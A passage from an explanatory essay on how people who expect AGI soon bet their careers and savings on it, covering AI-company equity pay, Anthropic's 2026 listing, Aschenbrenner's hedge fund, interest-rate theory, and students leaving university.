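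The AGI argument assumes secure property and political protection, usually without defending either. It leaves out inherited skills, because nobody would pay for human skill. Trammell and Patel point out that, unlike the planters' families, a family that lost its fortune could then never earn it back, and a family that kept its fortune would face no new rivals who had worked their way up. The measured rates of persistence, from Florence to China, all come from societies in which people could still work, so they don't show how fast positions would change without wages.

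Personal connections might keep their value after AGI, especially ties to whoever controls the state, but Russia's experience suggests that even those ties could be unreliable. Berezovsky helped reelect Yeltsin and served on the Kremlin's Security Council, yet he was in exile four years after the election.

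## Pay and equity at the leading AI companies

A job at a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable models, pays partly in equity. For most people who expect AGI soon, such a job is the closest available equivalent to the oil companies that the Russian oligarchs bid for. Nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees were millionaires on paper by the end of 19 November 2026, the day the company listed its shares.

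### How equity becomes money

In August 2026, Anthropic was advertising base pay of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Equity usually comes as stock options or restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the company grants it, so it is worth exercising only if the share price rises above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee has met certain conditions, and it keeps some value even if the share price falls.

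Both typically vest over four years. Many companies add a "cliff", which means nothing vests until the first anniversary, when a quarter of the grant vests at once. An employee who leaves loses whatever hasn't vested.

Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because the company normally restricts who may buy them. It can arrange a tender offer, in which it or outside investors buy employees' shares at a set price. Otherwise, employees wait for an initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange, and then usually for a lock-up of three to six months before they can sell.

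Suppose the engineer from earlier joins a company worth $500 billion, with shares at $100. She earns $350,000 a year and receives 20,000 stock units, of which 5,000 vest each year. The table shows her pay over four years if the share price stays at $100, and if the company's value triples or falls by 60% soon after she joins and then stays at the new level.

| | Unchanged | Triples | Falls by 60% |
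|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | $100 | $300 | $40 |
| Grant | $2.0m | $6.0m | $0.8m |
| Four years' salary | $1.4m | $1.4m | $1.4m |
| Total before tax | $3.4m | $7.4m | $2.2m |
| 20,000 options at $100 instead of the grant | $0 | $4.0m | $0 |

Companies usually grant more options than stock units to make up for the risk, so the last row isn't a like-for-like comparison. The table is also based on a constant number of shares. If the company issued 20% more shares on its way to $1.5 trillion, the price would reach $250 and her grant would be worth $5 million.

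### Salary, savings and career on one bet

A fall of 60% could cost her more than the table shows, because a company in that much trouble would probably cut staff. If she lost her job after two years, she would have earned $700,000 in salary and hold 10,000 shares worth $400,000. The total of $1.1 million is about a third of the $3.4 million she expected. Rival AI companies might not be hiring either, since AI companies' values tend to fall together. If she had bought a house in San Francisco, its price would also depend partly on the AI industry.

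Selling shares as they vest would reduce the risk from a fall in the share price, but people who think their shares will keep them out of the underclass may be reluctant to sell. In the United States, employees owe income tax on stock units based on the share price on the day they receive the shares. If an employee received 5,000 shares at $300 and half went to tax, she would keep 2,500 shares worth $750,000. If the price then fell 60%, her shares would be worth $300,000, and she would already have paid tax on the higher price.

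An engineer's equity in an AI company could protect her if AI made programmers unnecessary. She would lose her salary, but her shares might be worth far more, though only if her own employer was among the winners. A lawyer or a nurse could get the same protection by buying a few AI shares, without also depending on an AI company for a salary.

The company's success gives her another reason to stay. If its value tripled, she would give up 10,000 unvested shares worth $3 million by leaving after two years. Companies can also use equity to keep former employees quiet, as OpenAI threatened to do in its exit agreements until 2024.

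### Meta's offers and its rivals' answers

Pay for top AI researchers rose sharply in the summer of 2025. In June, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence group. Mark Zuckerberg recruited many of the group's other members himself.

Sam Altman claimed on his brother's podcast that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was being dishonest. He said that only a few senior leaders had offers of that size, and that the money was a whole package rather than a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who had just moved from OpenAI's Zurich office to Meta, called the $100 million bonus fake news. So packages of that size did exist, but there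 is little evidence that ordinary researchers received them as signing bonuses.

*The New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta, then accepted about $250 million after meeting Zuckerberg. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, refused a Meta package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years if the company's shares did extremely well. Meta called that description inaccurate and ridiculous. Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025.

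Pay also varied widely inside Meta. swyx puts pay in the superintelligence group above $25 million a year, compared with $500,000 for researchers in Meta's older AI laboratory. He gives no source for either figure, and $25 million was probably closer to what the star recruits earned than to typical pay in the group. That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division but spared the team of new recruits.

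OpenAI responded by offering its existing staff more money. Its research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that it was recalibrating pay, and in August 2025 it announced special awards for about 1,000 technical employees. The awards went to about a third of the staff and varied widely with role and seniority, so swyx overstates them in describing a $1.5 million bonus for every employee. In December, *The Wall Street Journal* calculated that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, roughly 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies in the year before they went public. A few very large grants can raise such an average considerably.

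In 2025 OpenAI also shortened its vesting cliff from twelve months to six, and in December it removed the cliff. A recruit who leaves after five months can now keep part of the equity grant, which makes joining less risky.

Anthropic chose not to match individual offers. Amodei said that the company paid people at a given level the same, and that Zuckerberg's interest in one researcher didn't make that person worth ten times as much as a colleague.

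### Share sales and Anthropic's listing

Before 2026, tender offers were the main way employees got cash for their shares. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes one from 2025, when Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion. Current and former staff with at least two years at the company could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each. OpenAI's October 2025 sale was much larger, totaling $6.6 billion at a company valuation of $500 billion.

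Selling in the buyback was sensible, but employees who did so missed a large gain. Anthropic's offer price in November 2026 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, 24 times its value at the time of the buyback. Someone who had sold $2 million of shares gave up shares worth as much as $49 million at that price, before accounting for dilution from any new shares issued since. Employees who saw colleagues do better by holding on may be slower to sell next time, though holding on at a company that failed would have left them with worthless shares.

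Anthropic went public at $83 a share. The stock opened at $111.50 and closed its first day at $97.17. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) puts the average employee's stake at about $44 million at the offer price. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) explains that this figure comes from adding 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion stock units, multiplying by $83, and dividing by 5,300 people.

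That average overstates what employees had already earned. They had not yet completed the service required for any of those 1.03 billion stock units, which account for about $85 billion of the $232 billion total. They could not exercise all the options either. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports paper gains of $119 billion on options at the end of September, of which $73 billion had vested. If the same proportion applied at $83 a share, vested gains would be roughly $87 billion, or about $16 million per employee. Former employees may hold some of those options, which would lower the figure, while shares that staff already owned outright would raise it.

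Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 5,100 Anthropic employees held more than $1 million in equity, up to 2,800 held more than $10 million and about 600 held more than $100 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees held more than $1 million. Both estimates come from models, and they differ partly because Sacra counts only vested equity and assumes a lower company value. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024. Even if all of them had stayed and held more than $10 million, about 1,860 of the 2,800 in Hill's estimate must have joined since, and most of their equity probably hadn't vested.

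When an employee joined Anthropic mattered more than their rank. Options granted through 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options at $1.30 in 2024, which were worth more than $1 billion at the offer price. An assistant given options on $100,000 worth of shares on the same terms would have gained about $6.3 million. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, told CNN that a very junior person who joined in 2023 or 2024 will probably do significantly better than a senior person who joined in early 2026, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*.

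Anthropic also let its staff sell unusually early. Non-founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to 35% more after the company reports its 2026 results. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German market report, lists four dates between 15 December and 2 February on which existing owners become free to sell up to 1.3 billion shares. Many employees must schedule their trades in advance to prevent insider trading.

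Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 within a week, 34% below their opening price, then recovered to $112 on 1 December. An employee with $10 million of stock at the opening price would have had $6.6 million at the lowest point. CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price* attributes much of the fall to industry-wide worries about returns on AI investment and to a brief leadership crisis at Nvidia, neither of which employees can control.

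A deeper fall is possible. In *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford professor, says that Anthropic had only just begun to make an operating profit, on thin margins, while committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power. He thinks the valuation assumes that it "wins at absolutely everything". Other analysts were much more positive, and most who cover the stock recommend buying it. If the shares fell 60% from the offer price, to about $33, those bought through options at the average exercise price of $2.91 would still be worth more than ten times what the holders paid. Stock units granted at $83 would lose 60% of their value.

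OpenAI's employees, who remain rich on paper, will have to wait for a public listing. Altman said in September that the listing had moved to 2027, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) puts it in the first half of that year. OpenAI also cut the valuation it was seeking in a private funding round from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors had shown less interest than it expected.

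### How many people could retire

Six months before the listing, Deedy Das, whose post on San Francisco salaries had started a debate about the underclass, claimed that about 10,000 people had each made well over $20 million in the AI boom. His count covered employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and Meta's elite AI team, as well as founders, according to The Decoder's *AI made a tiny slice of Silicon Valley filthy rich*. Das called the figure a "back of the envelope AI calculation" (*The haves and have nots of the AI gold rush*, 2026).

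Share sales before his post confirm only a small part of his claim. Nobody could have made $20 million from Anthropic's 2025 buyback alone, and OpenAI's $6.6 billion sale could have paid that much to at most 330 people. TokenFeed's *AI made 10000 people rich*, a weak source, reports that 75 people made $30 million each at OpenAI that autumn, which would be about a third of the sale.

Most employees keep far more than they sell, so the sales set a minimum. Hill's figures give a better idea of the total, and they imply that fewer than 2,800 Anthropic employees held more than $20 million even in November. For Das's number to be right, more than 7,000 people at the other companies would have needed to hold that much too. Nvidia could account for many of them, because it has tens of thousands of employees and its shares had risen roughly tenfold in five years, but it doesn't publish individual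 holdings. Nobody has confirmed Das's number, but it is possible, and it is easier to believe after Anthropic's listing than when he wrote it.

Das wrote that everyone outside the group feels they could work a well-paid job their whole lives and never get there. That comparison upset his readers, and it doesn't depend on the exact number. Housing is a concrete example. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, the real-estate company Redfin estimates that Anthropic's current and former employees could together afford 9% of all homes in San Francisco. The typical home there sold for $1.7 million in October, nearly 19% more than a year earlier. A nurse in the city could fall further behind even if AI replaced none of her work.

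### What the winners have promised to give away

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give 80% of their company shares to charity, well beyond Amodei's 10% pledge. With each founder's stake worth about $19.9 billion, the gifts would total about $111 billion and leave each founder with about $4 billion. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of shares, about 1.4% of their stakes, the day after the listing.

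Anthropic also matches employees' donations to charity. Those hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company donates three shares for each one pledged. Someone with $20 million vested could pledge $10 million and direct $40 million to charity. Later recruits can pledge up to a quarter, with a one-to-one match.

These promises are large even for rich philanthropists, but donors choose who benefits. A pledge to charity gives the nurse no claim on the money, and it does little to reduce the founders' control over how AI develops.

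### Why people take these jobs

Evidence about motives comes mostly from interviews, public statements and how people respond to offers. All of it is patchy, and the people involved have reasons to present themselves well.

Money clearly matters to applicants. Fore reports that some people applying to Anthropic spend more than $4,000 on private interview coaching. Aline Lerner, who runs a coaching company, points out that this makes sense if it raises someone's salary by $200,000. Anthropic's managers worry about the attraction of money and reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up AI for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote anonymously that he had said he would not be happy. He wanted both to do good and to build a lasting business, which is probably a common combination of motives.

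The question doesn't separate candidates well because anyone who prepares for the interview knows which answer sounds best. Refusing money is a stronger test of motive, and several researchers at Anthropic and Thinking Machines turned Meta down. But refusing could be profitable. An Anthropic researcher's $5 million of equity from when the company was valued at $61.5 billion would have been worth up to $120 million by the listing, ignoring dilution from new shares. That is more than most of the offers Meta is known to have made. Nobody could be sure of this in 2025, so some refusals probably reflected loyalty or interest in the work. Benson attributes Anthropic's low staff turnover to the fortune that employees would have given up by leaving.

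Researchers also choose jobs partly out of interest in the work. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that the researchers he was recruiting asked for as few people to manage and as many chips as possible. He had a motive to flatter them, but the request makes sense, since some experiments are possible only at a company with a great deal of computing power.

The fear of missing a last chance is harder to isolate as a motive. Yash Kadadi's peers, who saw 2026 as their last opportunity, were thinking of founding companies, and founders take a different kind of risk from employees. TBPN Digest's *Is the American dream obsolete* (2026) repeats a report that people at Anthropic skip contributions to their retirement accounts because they expect AI to make such savings irrelevant. If it were well documented, the report would be good evidence that they sincerely believe this, though they could also be skipping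 contributions because their shares make a retirement account look trivial.

Companies have reason to make the biggest offers even if nobody believes in a permanent underclass. If a company spends $100 billion a year on computing power, a researcher who makes its use 0.1% more efficient saves $100 million a year. Zuckerberg made much the same argument when he said that companies spending hundreds of billions should compete very hard for the 50 to 70 best researchers. Very few people have trained models at the largest scale, so they can bargain for a share of what they save. This explains Deitke's package, but the assistant with options got rich only because she joined early and the company's value soared.

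A newcomer in 2027 can't repeat her experience unless Anthropic keeps growing at a rate few companies have managed. Options granted at $1.30 rose about 64-fold by the listing. A grant at the offer price would match that return only if Anthropic were worth about $96 trillion, more than three times the yearly output of the United States. Only someone who believes that AGI will multiply the whole economy, and that Anthropic's shareholders will keep much of the gain, has reason to think this is still possible.

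## Funds and personal portfolios that bet on short timelines

People who don't work at a frontier AI company can still invest their savings in the industry. The best-known investor to do so because of an AGI forecast is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had never managed money before he founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness LP, named after his essay, in September 2024. A hedge fund pools money from rich people and institutions, and it can borrow to invest and bet against companies as well as on them. Aschenbrenner's early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe.

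### Situational Awareness LP

Aschenbrenner believed AI companies would need far more chips, electricity and data centers than investors expected. The fund invested in their suppliers, including the memory-chip makers SK Hynix, Kioxia and SanDisk, the power company Bloom Energy and the data-center operators CoreWeave and Nebius. In early 2025 it also bought a stake in Anthropic. It bet against software and outsourcing companies whose work AI might take over, such as Workday and Cognizant. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) had described the same pattern: if investors expected AGI, its owners and suppliers should gain value and anything it could replace should lose value.

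The table shows its returns after fees. The 2025 figure comes from a German article, *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), and the others from IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026).

| Period | Return | Value of $100 invested at the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | +193% | $293 |
| January–June 2026 | +439% | $1,579 |
| July–September 2026 | −65% | $553 |

At the end of September 2026, an investor who had joined at the start of 2025 still had more than five times her original investment, while one who had joined at the end of June 2026 had about a third of hers left.

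The fund's size is harder to establish. Most reports put its peak at $45 billion, but that includes borrowed money. The fund began 2026 with a little over $4 billion, and a 439% return would have turned that into about $22 billion of investors' money, which fits the "more than $20 billion" in Asianet Newsable's *AMD, BE, CRWV In Focus* (2026).

In July, AI hardware shares fell steeply. For every $100 of its investors' money, the fund held $160 of shares and $100 of short positions, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), a hostile account of the letter Aschenbrenner sent investors in November. In a short position, an investor sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back more cheaply. The short positions should have offset some of the losses, but Micron, which the fund had bet against, fell only about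 30% while SK Hynix and Kioxia fell 55–65%. The software and outsourcing shares it had bet against rose 30–50%.

The fund's banks demanded more collateral, and stocks traders associated with the fund came under growing pressure. Aschenbrenner compared this to a bank run, according to Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’*. At the end of July he sold about $16 billion of shares in a single block to Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund. The German article reports that the same shares rose 20% or more that day. In Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion*, he concedes that the fund should have lost at least half its value that month even if he had built it properly.

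Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund now owns its remaining shares outright. It expects to borrow and sell short again, though less than before, according to Zonebourse's *Le fonds de Leopold Aschenbrenner aurait perdu 65% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

### What the quarterly filings leave out

Large investment managers must report their US-traded holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission after each quarter on Form 13F. Journalists and small investors use these filings to track or copy well-known funds. The form omits short sales, private companies, most shares bought on foreign exchanges, cash and debt, but it includes options. A call option, the right to buy shares at a fixed price, gains value if the share price rises, and a put option, the right to sell shares at a fixed price, gains value if it falls. Managers report options at the value of the shares they cover, which can be many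 times what the options cost.

| Holdings on | Reported total | Main entries |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | $13.7bn | $8.46bn of bets against chipmakers |
| 30 June 2026 | $20.24bn | SanDisk $5.7bn, Micron $5.6bn, Bloom Energy $1.9bn, Nebius $1.2bn |
| 30 September 2026 | about $1.6bn | SharonAI shares $441m; call options covering about $1.04bn of shares |

The first row comes from Bankless' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's 'Situational Awareness' Files 13F Quarterly Investment Disclosure* (2026). More than half of that total was a bet that prices would fall, so it doesn't measure the fund's wealth or optimism. The $5.6 billion Micron entry in the second row could also mislead someone copying the fund's trades. It probably consisted largely of put options, since Aschenbrenner says he was betting against Micron in July. SK Hynix and Kioxia, whose falling share prices caused much of the loss, trade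 mainly in Seoul and Tokyo.

Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026) lists the holdings in the fund's latest filing, from September. Most are companies that run data centers or supply them with power and memory. The filing omits the fund's most successful investment, Anthropic, which was still private on that date. At the November offer price, the fund's Anthropic stake was worth 14.8 times what it had paid, according to Freedom Bunker. After Anthropic listed, about 70% of the portfolio was in public companies and 30% in private ones (Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says*).

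The filing was also out of date by the time it came out on 16 November. According to an analysis cited in NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026), every disclosed holding had fallen since 30 September. SharonAI fell 58% in October and another 11% in November. If the fund kept its SharonAI shares, their value fell from $441 million to about $165 million, a loss that the returns in the first table don't include.

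Aschenbrenner has become more confident since July. In his November letter, he forecasts superintelligence in 2028 and more than $1 trillion in combined revenue for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2027. He expects more than 400 of the companies in the S&P 500 to lose nearly all their value, possibly including Nvidia, and he expects bonds and real estate to collapse. The Mona Lisa is one asset he would like to own for the long run, because AI can't make another original. He sees a 10% chance that governments will shut AI down after a catastrophe, in which case he thinks stocks could fall 80%.

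### What AGI should do to interest rates

His forecast for bonds follows from an economic theory that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied to AI in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and later in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Aschenbrenner was among the people they thanked for comments. The theory concerns the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation:

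r = ρ + σ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is the expected growth rate and σ is how strongly people want to keep their consumption even from year to year. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now and some reason to borrow. If most people expect this, savings become scarce and borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

With impatience of 1% and a smoothing coefficient of 1, growth of 2% a year gives a rate of 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%. If AGI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 1% + 1 × 30% = 31%.

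Expecting a catastrophe also raises interest rates, because people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. In the post's example, someone thinks there is a 50% chance of human extinction next year. If she borrows $10 at a zero rate, she expects to repay only $5. She would want to borrow until the rate reached 100%, when she would have an equal chance of owing $20 or nothing. On this theory, both a very good and a very bad outcome from AI should push interest rates up, which makes rates a better test of investors' beliefs than share prices.

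Thirty-year real rates in the United States were 1.6% at the end of 2022. In Chow and colleagues' fuller model, the rate should have been 2.8% if nobody expected transformative AI, and 5.9% if investors gave it a 45% chance by 2043. A 50% chance by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points. They concluded that either AGI was a long way off or the market was badly wrong. Anyone who believed the market was wrong could bet on it by shorting long-term government bonds. A bond fund that loses about 20% of its value for each point that rates rise would fall by about 60% if rates rose by three points.

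### Why higher profits can come with lower share prices

A company's shares are worth its future profits, discounted by the interest rate. At a rate of 3%, a company that will pay out a single profit of $100 in ten years is worth 100 / 1.03^10, or about $74, today. If AGI quadruples the profit but raises the rate to 31%, the company is worth 400 / 1.31^10, or about $27, which is almost two-thirds less.

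Ten years of 30% growth would make the economy about 11 times as large as ten years of 2% growth. A company whose profit kept pace with the economy would be worth about $76, almost the same as before, so with a smoothing coefficient of 1, only companies that outgrow the economy gain value. With a coefficient of 2, the interest rate would be 5% under 2% growth and 61% under 30% growth, and even the company that kept pace would fall from about $61 to less than $10.

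Economists disagree about the coefficient. Chow and colleagues cite one estimate, based on the behavior of mortgage borrowers, that implies a value of about 10. At that value, faster growth would lower share prices sharply. They add other reasons for caution about AI shares. An unaligned AI could make every share worthless, a government could nationalize the winning company, and ordinary investors might not be able to buy shares in the winner. Land and raw materials could soar in value if machines can't substitute for them, but high interest rates also lower their value.

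### What bond markets have shown

Real rates have risen since Chow and colleagues wrote. On 19 November 2026, the US government sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds at a real rate of 2.9%, the highest at auction since 2002, according to *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026). That rate is still ordinary, since with impatience of 1% and a coefficient of 1 it corresponds to growth of 1.9% a year. The change may be more informative than the level, because the model predicted rates that were too high even before the AI boom. The ten-year real rate has risen by 1.3 points since the end of 2022. In Chow and colleagues' model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 points to the thirty-year rate, so the rise could fit a modest belief in AGI if AI explained all of it.

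This year's rise in bond yields probably doesn't reflect expectations of AGI soon. Morningstar's *What's Actually Driving Bond Yields Higher* (2026) attributes much of the rise to a strong economy and heavy spending on data centers. Two-year yields rose by 1.17 percentage points and thirty-year yields by only 0.49. If investors had come to expect explosive growth from about 2030, thirty-year yields should have risen more than two-year yields. A German analysis, *US-Anleihen* (2026), attributes the November jump to expected rate rises by the Federal Reserve.

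In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) measured US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner. The evidence is fairly strong over a window of three weeks on either side of a release and weaker over six.

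Investors seem to care about AI progress, but yields fell, whereas Chow and colleagues predicted they would rise. In the simplest model, falling yields would mean investors expected slower consumption growth or a smaller risk of catastrophe. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which growth speeds up but most people don't benefit.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has written one paper in which interest rates rise and another in which they fall. Blockworks explains that in the first, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people race to invest before AI does most of the work, because afterwards they can earn money only by owning part of the AI. That race drives interest rates up. In the second, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest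 rate falls almost to zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

The second result makes sense if AI news makes shareholders richer and leaves everyone else worried about their future income, because worried people buy safe bonds, which pushes rates down. If so, widespread fear of a permanent underclass would itself lower interest rates. Low rates would then not show whether investors expect AGI, and the bond market would be a much poorer test of their beliefs than it looked in 2023. Betting against bonds has also been a poor way to profit from AGI. *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), a scorecard of his essay's forecasts, found that Nvidia shares and gas turbines had paid off by May 2026, while a "big bond short" on real rates above 10% had not.

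### What private savers do

Evidence about private savers is mostly anecdotal. The simplest strategy is to put much of one's savings into a few AI companies, but the outcome depends heavily on when one buys. Shares in the memory-chip maker SanDisk, adjusted for a split, rose from $11 to $292 and then fell below $80. An early buyer who held on still had about seven times her original investment, while someone who bought at the peak had lost nearly three-quarters of the money. Aschenbrenner's approach also requires selling repeatedly, because he expects some of today's winners, such as Nvidia, to become worthless later.

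Some people borrow to invest more. Suppose the engineer has $100,000, borrows $60,000 against it and buys $160,000 of AI shares. If the shares fall by half, she has $80,000 of shares and owes $60,000, so she has lost 80% of her own money. Her broker may sell the shares to recover the loan, and then a later rebound wouldn't help her. The fixed-rate mortgage that Todd suggested carries less of this risk, because the lender usually can't demand early repayment if prices fall. She would still have to make the monthly payments if AI took her job.

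Others save less. Some Anthropic staff reportedly skip retirement contributions, which fits the interest-rate theory. Chow and colleagues write that someone who thinks markets underestimate AGI should save less, or even borrow to spend or give money away now. That advice suits people who expect extinction or abundance, but someone who fears a permanent underclass has a reason to save more.

Skipping contributions can also be costly for someone with very short timelines, because many American employers add to what their staff save. If the engineer puts $10,000 of salary into her retirement account and her employer adds $5,000, she has $15,000. Early withdrawals usually incur a 10% penalty on top of income tax. If she left the company two years later and withdrew everything, she would have $13,500 before income tax, even with no investment growth, provided the employer's share had vested. She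 would have had $10,000 before tax if she had skipped the contribution.

### Indirect stakes in private companies

As private companies have come to hold a larger share of corporate capital, small investors have looked for ways to buy into them before they go public. One way is through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company or partnership that exists only to hold shares in another company. An organizer with access to the shares collects money from investors, who own part of the vehicle rather than the shares. American law generally limits such offers to people who earn more than $200,000 a year or have a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home.

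The organizers charge fees, and some vehicles own shares only through another vehicle, which charges its own. If each of two layers takes 5% at the start and 20% of any gain, an investor who puts in $50,000 gets $45,125 of shares. If the shares triple, they are worth $135,375. The inner vehicle takes $17,575 of the gain and the outer one takes $13,560, so she receives about $104,000. She would have $150,000 if she had owned the shares directly, so fees take nearly half of the gain.

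She also has to trust that the shares exist and that the company accepts the arrangement. In August 2025, OpenAI warned that firms were offering access to its shares without permission, and that it would not recognize transfers made without its consent, which could leave the buyers with nothing. A month earlier, it had disowned the "OpenAI tokens" that the trading app Robinhood was giving to European customers, saying they were not OpenAI equity. Anthropic reportedly told one of its backers, Menlo Ventures, to invest its own money and not use an SPV. Anthropic is now listed, so anyone with a brokerage account can buy its shares without such a vehicle, but OpenAI will remain private until at least 2027.

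### The case against the bet

Many technologies have enriched their users more than their investors. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their inventions created in the second half of the 20th century, while competition passed most of the rest on to consumers. Hundreds of companies made cars in the United States in the early 1900s. The car transformed the country, but most of those companies disappeared and their shareholders lost their money.

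AI companies could do better if AGI lets one of them stay ahead of its rivals permanently, since an AI that does research could widen the lead each month. Aschenbrenner's valuation of Anthropic depends on something close to this. According to IBTimes UK, his fund projects that Anthropic's annualized revenue will reach $420 billion to $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, while analysts expect about $130 billion for the full year. The figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large. Gavin Baker, an investor at Atreides, cautioned that the thesis depends on the leading companies keeping their advantages. If several companies sell equally good AI, or give it away, their customers will receive most of the benefit.

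The bet may also pay off when money matters least, either because abundance is shared or because humans have lost control. Aschenbrenner expects his largest gains in 2027 and superintelligence a year later, which leaves little time to enjoy the money. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' post wrote, "I have 8-figure assets but 3 years left of (normal) life."

Chow and colleagues reply that an investor can profit as soon as other investors change their minds, possibly long before AGI arrives. The profits would be most useful during the transition to AGI, and AI shares could then work as insurance for the engineer, provided they rise when her job disappears. But in July 2026, AI suppliers' shares collapsed, while shares in companies that AI was supposed to take business from went up. A saver who had lost her job that month would have had to sell at the bottom, as the fund did.

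## Career choices of students and young workers who expect AGI soon

Young people usually have few savings to put into AI shares, but they can choose how to use the next few years of their lives. Those who expect AGI soon draw opposite conclusions. Some leave university, start companies or work extreme hours to earn what they can before they expect wages to disappear. Others decide that studying or saving is pointless because they think the career they would be preparing for won't exist.

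### Leaving early and working late

In August 2025, *Forbes* reported that students had left Harvard and MIT because of AGI. Landymore's *AGI In the Sky* quotes one of them, Alice Blair of MIT: "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI." She went on to work for an AI safety organization. Adam Kaufman left Harvard for Redwood Research, which studies deceptive AI systems, and his brother, roommate and girlfriend took leave to work at OpenAI.

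Blair feared extinction rather than an underclass. Nikola Jurković, a former leader of Harvard's student AI safety group, gave the economic version of the argument. He told *Forbes* that if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, each year of college uses up one of the few years you have to work.

These are a handful of students at two universities with a total of about 11,000 undergraduates. Others probably left without talking to a reporter, but even 50 departures would be less than half a percent. Landymore adds that many students are dropping out to join AI startups. They may simply have had good offers, and Silicon Valley admired dropouts long before people there began to fear an underclass.

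Working long hours is probably a more common way to hurry. The 996 schedule, a 72-hour week of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, comes from Chinese technology companies. China's highest court declared it illegal in 2021, and some San Francisco startups have since adopted it. In 2025 the payments company Ramp found that businesses in the city were spending more on Saturday meals than in earlier years, which suggests that more people were working on Saturdays.

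According to an essay in Datastream, people who joke about the underclass are often working harder than ever. One friend of the writer wanted more than $20 million because an AI-focused private school costs $75,000 a year. The essay compares these people to the Calvinists whom the sociologist Max Weber described in 1905, who believed that God had already chosen who would be saved. They worked relentlessly for signs that they were among the chosen, but no amount of work could settle the question. Founders might like the underclass story because employees will accept a 72-hour week more readily if they think it will save them. The observations about overwork come from one writer's acquaintances, though, and people in Silicon Valley overworked before this fear arose.

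### Giving up on plans

People who give up are harder to document, because someone who quietly stops studying rarely makes the news. The clearest cases concern savings. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety expects everything to be automated before he could draw a pension. Both work full time on reducing the danger from AI, which shows that someone can stop saving and still work with urgency.

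The Chinese term *tangping*, or "lying flat", describes a broader kind of withdrawal, in which people refuse to compete for a career at all. In jasmi.news, Sun describes young people in the city of Dali who read tarot cards on the street, and others who work a few hours a day and spend the rest with friends. She calls lying flat a niche phenomenon, and AI did little to cause it. China expanded its universities rapidly from 1999 and ended up with more graduates than office jobs. Still, it illustrates what some young people do when they think effort is no longer rewarded.

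Most students probably fall somewhere in between. Shloka Bhattacharyya, who is due to graduate in 2028, wrote in *Is AI Going to Trap You in a Permanent Underclass?* (The Wesleyan Argus) that AI is unlikely to replace most jobs, but that people should still be terrified of it happening. She said she didn't know whether there will be a permanent underclass.

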